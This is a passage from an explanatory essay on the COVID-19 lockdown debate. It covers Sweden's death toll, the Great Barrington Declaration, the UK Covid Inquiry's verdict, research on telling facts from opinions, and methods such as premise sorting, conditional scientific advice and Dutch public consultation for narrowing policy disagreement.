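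The conclusions people draw from Sweden's death toll depend largely on which countries and years they compare. By the end of July 2020, Sweden had recorded more than 5,700 COVID-19 deaths and Norway about 255, so Sweden's rate per person was more than ten times Norway's. WHO's first estimates of excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, published in 2022, were about 56 a year per 100,000 people in Sweden, 109 in Britain and roughly none in Norway. At Britain's rate, Sweden, with 10.3 million people, would have had about 11,000 more deaths over the two years, and at Norway's rate about 11,500 fewer. Norway and Finland then had many excess deaths in 2022, after they had reopened, so in some calculations that include that year, Sweden's excess death rate is equal to or lower than its neighbours'.

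Critics of lockdown usually compare Sweden with Britain, Italy or Spain, and supporters compare it with Norway. Norway is the better comparison for most purposes, because its households, health care and public trust are more like Sweden's. The comparison with Norway suggests that acting earlier would have saved thousands of Swedish lives before vaccines arrived, but it does not show that Sweden needed a long lockdown, since Norway relaxed many of its rules within a few months.

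### Later verdicts

Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, politics professors at Princeton, have made the best-known academic case that the dissenters deserved a better hearing. In their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025), they argue that plans written before the pandemic included doubts about whether closures would work and warnings about their costs, yet officials, journalists and universities shunned people who raised the same doubts in 2020. They also find that American states with longer restrictions did not have clearly lower COVID-19 death rates before vaccines became available.

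Critics object that the states did not face the same epidemic. The virus spread widely in New York and New Jersey before anyone knew how to treat the disease, and both later kept strict rules, so a simple comparison of states makes strict rules look useless. This objection weakens the book's claim about the effect of restrictions much more than its claim that scientists and officials handled dissent badly, which does not depend on whether the dissenters were right.

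The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, reached a very different verdict in November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes the response of the country's four governments as "too little, too late". It concludes that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 undoubtedly saved lives, but became inevitable only because ministers had failed to act sooner. It also concludes that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October 2020, around the time the Declaration appeared, could have shortened England's November lockdown or avoided it altogether.

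The summary doesn't mention the Declaration or focused protection, so it is at most an indirect verdict on them, but its criticism of ministers for neglecting disadvantaged people supports the dissenters' complaints. In the fuller summary reprinted by East Devon Watch, the Inquiry criticises the advice on economic and social effects for being much less transparent than the scientific advice.

The Office for Statistics Regulation has since criticised how the Inquiry presented its most quoted figure, about 23,000 fewer deaths in England if lockdown had begun a week earlier. Its letter of February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, objected to the claim that modelling had "established" this. The regulator also learned from Neil Ferguson that the modellers had moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The figure therefore estimates the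 benefit of introducing both sooner, and cannot show how much of that benefit came from compulsion, which is what the scientists were arguing about. Replying for the Inquiry in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah said that "established" had been too definite, but that the Inquiry's conclusion rested on all the evidence and had not changed.

Opponents of lockdown had expected little from the Inquiry. In an open letter, *Analysis of UK Covid Inquiry*, Bardosh and Gupta had asked it to call more experts with critical views. After the report was published, Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complained that it took too many premises at face value, and a writer in UnHerd accused it of ignoring peer-reviewed research on lockdowns and mortality. The last complaint is partly fair, but a small average effect on mortality, like the one Herby and colleagues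 estimated, would not refute a finding about the effect of a one-week delay in England.

### Signatures, motives and reputations

Both groups tried to show that scientists were on their side. Jeanne Lenzer reported in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that almost 6,300 doctors and public health scientists had signed the Declaration by 7 October. By August 2023 it had about 937,000 signatures, but the form let anyone sign as a "concerned citizen". The Memorandum had collected more than 6,900 signatures from scientists, researchers and health workers soon after it appeared. None of these numbers measures scientific opinion, because people who disagreed with a document didn't sign it.

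Others attacked the authors' motives. The fact-checking site PolitiFact noted that a libertarian think tank, the American Institute for Economic Research, had hosted the meeting at Great Barrington. The British blog Tax Research UK, in *The Great Barrington Declaration has nothing to do with epidemiology* (2020), attributed the document to far-right economics. Critics could have questioned motives on the other side too, since one of the Memorandum's authors declared that he was working with Pfizer on animal studies of the virus. Neither connection helps to estimate how many care home residents would have caught the virus under focused protection.

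On 8 October 2020 Francis Collins, the director of the US National Institutes of Health, wrote to Anthony Fauci and other colleagues about the "three fringe epidemiologists" and called for a "quick and devastating published take down" of their premises. He was entitled to disagree with them, and a published rebuttal is a normal way to do so. But he ran the world's largest public funder of medical research, and young scientists who depended on its grants would have had reason to keep doubts to themselves once they knew his view.

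Woolhouse thought that something similar had happened in Britain, where SAGE got caught up in trying to disprove the Declaration. If he is right, the quarrel made officials less likely to look for better ways to protect care homes, which both documents had asked for. Alwan and colleagues added to the quarrel by putting "scientific consensus" in their title. Health officials widely agreed that infecting people to reach herd immunity was a bad idea, and *Analyzing natural herd immunity media discourse* found no dissent among those quoted in British and American news. But agreement on the facts could not settle how much schooling a country should give up.

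Scientists on both sides were abused for their positions. Gupta described insults and threats in press articles in autumn 2020. The Inquiry condemned the threats against government advisers, and suggested that ministers had encouraged them by claiming to follow the science, which made it look as if SAGE alone had taken the decisions. People who have been abused for a position probably find it harder to revise in public. Scientists' standing has also changed with governments. Rochelle Walensky, who co-wrote the Memorandum, became director of the CDC in 2021, and Bhattacharya took over Collins's old post in 2025.

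### How much of it was about values

The two groups disagreed about values less than their language suggests. Both were concerned about the poor, and each argued that the other's policy would hurt them more. Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya would also have let people at higher risk take part in normal life if they wished, so Alwan and colleagues' ethical objection to isolating them depends on the factual claim that, with the virus everywhere, they would have had to choose between isolation and serious danger.

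But some of the disagreement was about values. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of WHO, said that letting a poorly understood virus spread freely was "simply unethical". Someone who believes a government must never plan to let people catch a dangerous disease would reject focused protection even if it saved lives overall. Its supporters held that a government is just as responsible for undetected cancers and children's lost schooling while it holds the virus back. More data about COVID-19 cannot settle which view of responsibility is right.

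Still, most of the argument concerned what would happen, above all in care homes and in the vaccine trials.

Collins said in 2023 that public health officials had attached "infinite value" to stopping the disease and none to the disruption of people's lives. But even an official who counted only deaths would have had to choose focused protection if care homes and families could have kept infections among the vulnerable below 9%, and reject it otherwise.

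## Ways of locating and narrowing the disagreement

Supporters and opponents of focused protection accused each other of injustice, although they disagreed mainly about how many vulnerable people would catch COVID-19. People who mistake a dispute about forecasts for one about ethics will try to resolve it in the wrong way. Several methods can show where two people disagree, and some can also narrow the disagreement. All of them require people to recognise what kind of claim they are arguing about.

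### Telling facts from opinions

Many people find it hard to tell statements of fact from statements of opinion. A statement of fact is one that objective evidence can prove or disprove, so it may be false. *Fact-opinion differentiation* (Mettler and Mondak, 2024) reports a March 2019 survey that asked 2,500 Americans to classify 12 claims as one or the other. Nearly half of the respondents (45.7%) did no better than chance.

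Only 26% of respondents to Mettler and Mondak's survey recognised "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old" as a statement of fact. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many of the others thought people who say this are wrong but entitled to their opinion. The opposite mistake is to treat an opinion, such as "unemployment is too high", as a statement of fact. In a pandemic, someone who mistakes a factual claim for an opinion may see no point in checking whether hospitals inflated the death count, while someone who mistakes an opinion for a fact may think that "the death toll was unacceptable" needs no defence.

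Many errors also followed party lines. People who felt more warmly about their own party's leaders and more coldly about the other's more often classified claims that suited their side as facts and claims that suited the other side as opinions. Education and political knowledge reduced the other errors but hardly affected the partisan ones. Mettler and Mondak want journalists to explain the difference between fact and opinion, but their results suggest that this would help the most partisan people least.

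Some of this bias comes from people answering insincerely to express their political views. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair ran four experiments with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel. Before asking whether a statement was a fact or an opinion, they asked some participants whether they agreed with it or thought it accurate. These participants then had less reason to express their view through the second answer, and the gap between political camps shrank. Graham and Yair estimate that insincere answers inflate the gap by 50–60% in the United States, so a sincere gap of 10 points would appear as 15 or 16. Accuracy did not improve, however, because some people had been giving the right answer for partisan reasons too.

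Forecasts and causal claims don't fit well as either facts or opinions. Mettler and Mondak mention an earlier survey in which most people called a prediction about counter-terrorism policy an opinion. People who think this way would also call "closing schools will save few lives" an opinion, and might not look for evidence for or against it.

### Sorting the premises

Sorting arguments into five kinds of premise avoids this problem. Koçak and colleagues did this for the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence, using interviews from nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. Two language models separately broke each speaker's argument into premises, including unstated ones, and a third model reconciled their versions. The models then compared optimists with pessimists to find the premises on which they contradicted each other. On whether AI threatens human survival, current facts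 made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the underlying disagreements, while causal claims and forecasts made up about two thirds of those disagreements. On relationships with AI, values and definitions played a larger part because speakers disagreed about what counts as a genuine human connection, but this difference could be due to chance. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they reviewed, but they did not check the comparisons between speakers. Finding the source of a disagreement may not end it, since in an earlier project, experts with opposing views on AI risk worked together for months and their views barely moved closer.

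Two people can do something similar without software by exchanging one premise at a time and seeing whether their conclusions change. Suppose Nora and Omar disagree about closing a city's schools for a month. Both expect 1,000 deaths if the schools stay open, and both put the harm of closing them at 300 million euros. Nora thinks closure would prevent 20% of the deaths and values each death prevented at 2 million euros. That makes the benefit 400 million, so she supports closure. Omar thinks it would prevent 10% and values each death prevented at 2.5 million. That makes the benefit 250 million, so he opposes it.

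Omar values lives more than Nora does, though she may suspect that he cares less about the deaths. If they swap the values they place on lives, neither changes sides, because her benefit rises to 500 million and his falls to 200 million. If they swap their estimates of what closing schools achieves, both change sides, so they should be arguing about how much schools spread the virus.

This works only if people state the premises they really rely on. Someone who has already decided can replace each premise that fails, as the partisans did when they found new explanations for good or bad economic news. Nora and Omar can guard against this by saying in advance what evidence would change their minds. By their own figures, Nora should support closure if it prevents more than 15% of the deaths, and Omar if it prevents more than 12%. They would agree if a good study found 20% or 5%, but if it found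 13% they would have to swap sides, with Omar supporting closure and Nora opposing it.

### Advice under several value assumptions

Advisers can also narrow a disagreement by showing how the conclusion depends on values. Robinson and colleagues assessed social distancing in the United States under three rules for valuing lives, so readers can see which conclusion follows from the rule they accept.

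*Addressing the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ferranna, Sevilla and Bloom, 2021) compares benefit-cost analysis with two methods that judge a policy by people's well-being, as Matthew Adler recommends. Utilitarianism adds up well-being, while prioritarianism gives extra weight to the badly off. Both usually give a euro more weight when it goes to a poorer household. Ferranna and colleagues conclude that caring more about distribution can favour either stricter or looser measures, depending on whether the disease or the restrictions fall harder on the poor. Two people who both put the poor first may therefore disagree about the measures only because they disagree about which harms the poor more.

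Suppose that extending a lockdown by a month gives each richer household protection worth 700 euros and costs it 500 euros. Each poorer household, whose members cannot work from home, gets protection worth 500 euros at a cost of 600 euros. The table gives the net benefit for one household of each kind.

| How a euro counts | Lockdown alone | Lockdown, with 200 euros paid by the richer household to the poorer one |
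|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | +100 | +100 |
| Three times as much for the poorer household | −100 | +300 |

People who count euros differently disagree about the lockdown without the payment, but both groups can accept it with the payment, even though they still disagree about values. A report that gave only one verdict would probably have missed this solution. That solution would not satisfy someone who objects to compulsory payments of this kind, or who thinks that the state must never confine healthy people.

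British ministers' early promise to "follow the science" left no room for advice of this kind. The Philosophers' Magazine points out that other governments, including Sweden's, also claimed to be led by scientific advice, yet adopted very different measures. An essay published by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics compares the problem to measuring inflation. The prices of different goods rise at different rates, so pensioners and union negotiators may want to track different baskets, and science alone cannot determine which basket is right.

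In a podcast from the University of Colorado Boulder (2023), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr describes several roles for scientists. A science arbiter answers specific questions, for example on a committee that advises on vaccine approval. An advocate tries to narrow the choice, usually to one preferred outcome. An honest broker sets out what policymakers could do and leaves the choice to them. According to 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, organisations act as honest brokers more often than individuals do.

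The philosopher Andrew Schroeder (2022) argues in *An Ethical Framework for Presenting Scientific Results to Policy-Makers* that scientists should help policymakers make informed decisions, as doctors should help patients. A good surgeon finds out whether a patient cares more about living longer or about walking without pain, and explains the operation accordingly. Likewise, an adviser to a minister who is most worried about schools should say what each option would mean for schools. Schroeder accepts that his proposal conflicts with standard scientific practice.

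### Recommendations in an emergency

British advisers sometimes did more than set out options. Birch (2021), in *Science and policy in extremis*, uses SAGE's published records to trace what its scientists told ministers in early 2020. He calls advice "normatively light" if it describes what each option would achieve without endorsing any, and "normatively heavy" if it recommends one.

SAGE's advice was mostly light until the end of February. Neil Ferguson, one of its members, told a parliamentary committee in March that "SAGE does not recommend policy". But on 5 March SAGE advised that "the science supports" isolating people with symptoms and their families and, about two weeks later, shielding the vulnerable. It recommended no other measures. On 16 March its modelling group said that a much stricter strategy, including school closures, "should be followed as soon as practical". Two days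 later SAGE backed closing schools, and they closed on 20 March.

Birch thinks heavy advice is normally wrong because it creates an accountability gap. Whether to close schools depends partly on how bad it is for children to miss lessons and for hospitals to overflow. If advisers make that judgement, voters cannot remove them for it, and ministers can simply say they trusted their advisers, so nobody has to defend the values behind the decision.

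Birch makes an exception for grave emergencies. Advisers may recommend one policy if they have good reason to think it is the best way to avert a catastrophe, if a list of options would not reliably lead ministers to choose it, and if the catastrophe would be bad enough to outweigh the advisers' duty to leave the choice to elected politicians. He thinks the advice given in mid-March met these conditions.

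The advice of 5 March is a problem for this exception. SAGE favoured milder measures because it feared that strict ones would lead to a disastrous second wave in the autumn. Birch replies that this belief was unjustified because it rested on weak assumptions, including that restrictions would be imposed only once, for 13 to 17 weeks, and that no vaccine would arrive in time. He is probably right, but the advisers presumably thought their reasons were good, so an exception for justified advisers gives little protection against those who wrongly believe they are justified.

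Advisers can give conditional advice and still be urgent. "If you are not willing to let hospitals turn patients away, close the schools this week" is as clear as an order, but it leaves the minister responsible for deciding whether turning patients away is acceptable.

### Whether advisers can keep their values out

Conditional advice still contains the advisers' values, as Birch accepts, because somebody has to decide which options to include. He found no evidence in the published records that SAGE had considered closing schools repeatedly until a vaccine arrived before Ferguson and colleagues modelled it on 16 March. Until then, a minister who would have preferred that policy could not have found it in the advice. Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, points out that scientists also raise the alarm, frame problems and formulate policies. Values can enter at each of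 these stages, and also through judgements about doubtful evidence, which philosophers discuss under the heading of inductive risk.

This objection shows that advice cannot be value-free, but some value judgements matter much more than others. Birch calls a judgement momentous to the extent that decisions depend on it. Advisers can look for momentous judgements by changing each assumption and seeing whether the verdict changes. Even four assumptions with three settings each give 81 combinations, too many to report, but advisers can report the few changes that reverse the verdict. They can also ask people with different priorities to suggest options before the modelling begins.

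When advisers have to choose a value themselves, many philosophers think they should use the public's values. Schroeder (2016), in *Using Democratic Values in Science*, objects that this places a moral burden on some scientists, who may have to support policies they strongly oppose. Using the public's values also requires somebody to find out what those values are.

### Asking the public

*Public participation in crisis policymaking* (Mouter, Hernandez and Itten, 2021) describes an online exercise that put people in the position of the Dutch government in spring 2020, when it was deciding how to ease its first lockdown. Participants saw eight ways of relaxing the rules between 20 May and 20 July, such as reopening restaurants and entertainment venues or letting care homes admit visitors. For each option they read estimates of additional deaths among people above and below age 70, lasting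 injuries, households spared a loss of income, and added pressure on the health system. They could recommend any combination, or none, as long as the total pressure on the health system rose by no more than 50%.

The researchers gave different people different estimates to see how the figures affected their choices. They ran the exercise with 3,358 members of a survey panel, selected to match the population by age and gender, and also opened it to everyone. The media covered it widely, and 26,293 more people took part. The researchers began designing the exercise on 9 April and gave the government the final results on 6 May. A citizens' assembly, in which a small group hears from experts and discusses a question, usually takes much longer. Ireland's assembly on abortion took more than a year.

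Most participants wanted some relaxation, but not enough to badly overload hospitals. The most popular option was reopening "contact professions", whose workers have close contact with clients. Participants gave one death below the age of 70 about as much weight as 1.7 deaths above it. This estimate is rough, and the published margins of error do not quite rule out equal weights.

Mouter and colleagues also calculated which of the eight options, alone or combined, best fitted people's preferences under different forecasts. With average estimates of the effects, the best choice was to reopen contact professions and most other businesses and let relatives from different households meet. With the most pessimistic estimates, it was to reopen only contact professions. With the most optimistic, it included five options. Reopening contact professions was therefore the safest recommendation, because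 it did not depend on which forecast was right.

Participants in Mouter and colleagues' study strongly opposed lifting all restrictions only in the northern provinces, although infections there were low and several scientists had argued for it. Mouter and colleagues emphasise that people wanted unity and equal treatment. But in a sample of 600 participants' written reasons, 122 said the plan was unenforceable because people would travel north, and 113 said it would undermine solidarity. Another proposal was to exempt people with immunity, which 121 opposed because the tests were unreliable and 70 because it would divide society. Much of the opposition therefore rested on factual claims, which better tests or travel data could have changed.

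The open group was not a fair sample of the country, because people chose whether to take part and campaigners could have encouraged supporters to join. On average, open participants recommended options that would raise pressure on the health system by 32%, compared with 28% in the panel. This four-point difference was enough to affect the verdict on reopening restaurants and entertainment venues. In the panel, 20% recommended it and 45% opposed it, while in the open group more people recommended it than opposed it.

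The main analysis combined the two groups, so about 89% of its data came from volunteers. Highly educated people were overrepresented, but correcting for this did not change the best combination. The correction cannot account for the possibility that people fed up with the lockdown were more likely to volunteer. The panel is therefore the better guide to Dutch opinion, though the open exercise is more useful for collecting arguments that officials had missed.

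Without a comparison group, the researchers could not tell whether the exercise had brought participants' views closer together. About a third of participants said it had changed their opinion, and 40% said being involved made it easier to accept the government's decision, but only 18% expected to follow the rules more closely as a result. On 6 May the government decided to start by reopening contact professions, though Mouter and colleagues do not know whether their results influenced that decision. Sixty-nine per cent of participants thought expert advice should count for more than citizens' advice, and 5% thought the reverse.

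### When careful people still disagree

Some disagreement will remain even if people sort their premises, read conditional advice and answer well-designed questions. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls listed reasons why people who think carefully and in good faith can reach different conclusions, and called them the burdens of judgement.

People may disagree because the evidence is complex and conflicting, as it was for the effect of lockdowns. They can agree on which considerations matter but weigh them differently, or draw the boundaries of a vague concept such as "vulnerable" in different places. Experience also shapes how people judge evidence and values, so an intensive care nurse and a restaurant owner may see the same epidemic differently without either being foolish or selfish. Finally, no society can make room for every value, so some choices involve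 a loss whichever option people choose.

Rawls was mainly concerned with how people who hold different religious and moral doctrines can live under the same constitution. His point also applies to a lockdown, because a government has to adopt one policy for people who reasonably disagree about it. The government cannot expect people on the losing side to agree that they were wrong, but it can use a decision process they have reason to accept.

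Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed conditions for a fair decision process in health care, where insurers and public health services have to refuse some treatments. Decision-makers should publish their reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, let people appeal, revise decisions when new evidence arrives, and make sure these conditions are met. For a lockdown, this might mean publishing the value assumptions behind it, holding a vote in parliament and setting a date for review. Governments often did not meet these conditions. Mouter and colleagues cite an analysis of Germany's early response to COVID-19, according to which leaders negotiated the measures ad hoc and largely bypassed the parliamentary system.

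Rawls did not think that all disagreement was reasonable. He also named prejudice, bias, self-interest and wilfulness as causes, and these give nobody a reason to respect the conclusion. This is a reply to critics who object that talk of reasonable disagreement excuses error, because someone who ignores good evidence can say that people simply see things differently. Mettler and Mondak similarly fear that people will "agree to disagree" about the unemployment rate. Careful people can disagree about how much a year of life at 85 should count, but the claim in April 2020 that the official American death count was too high went against the available evidence. Forecasts can also stop being reasonable. In May 2020 a careful person could doubt that a vaccine would come soon, but not after Britain had begun vaccinating that December.

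A harder version of the objection is that people also disagree about which disagreements are reasonable and which procedures are fair. The Dutch participants who wanted experts to count for more would design different procedures from the few who wanted citizens to count for more. No neutral judge can settle this, and a rule that the mistaken side must give way would not help, because each side would think the other was mistaken. Publishing the reasons for decisions and reviewing those decisions at least gives people a chance to expose mistakes, including the majority's.
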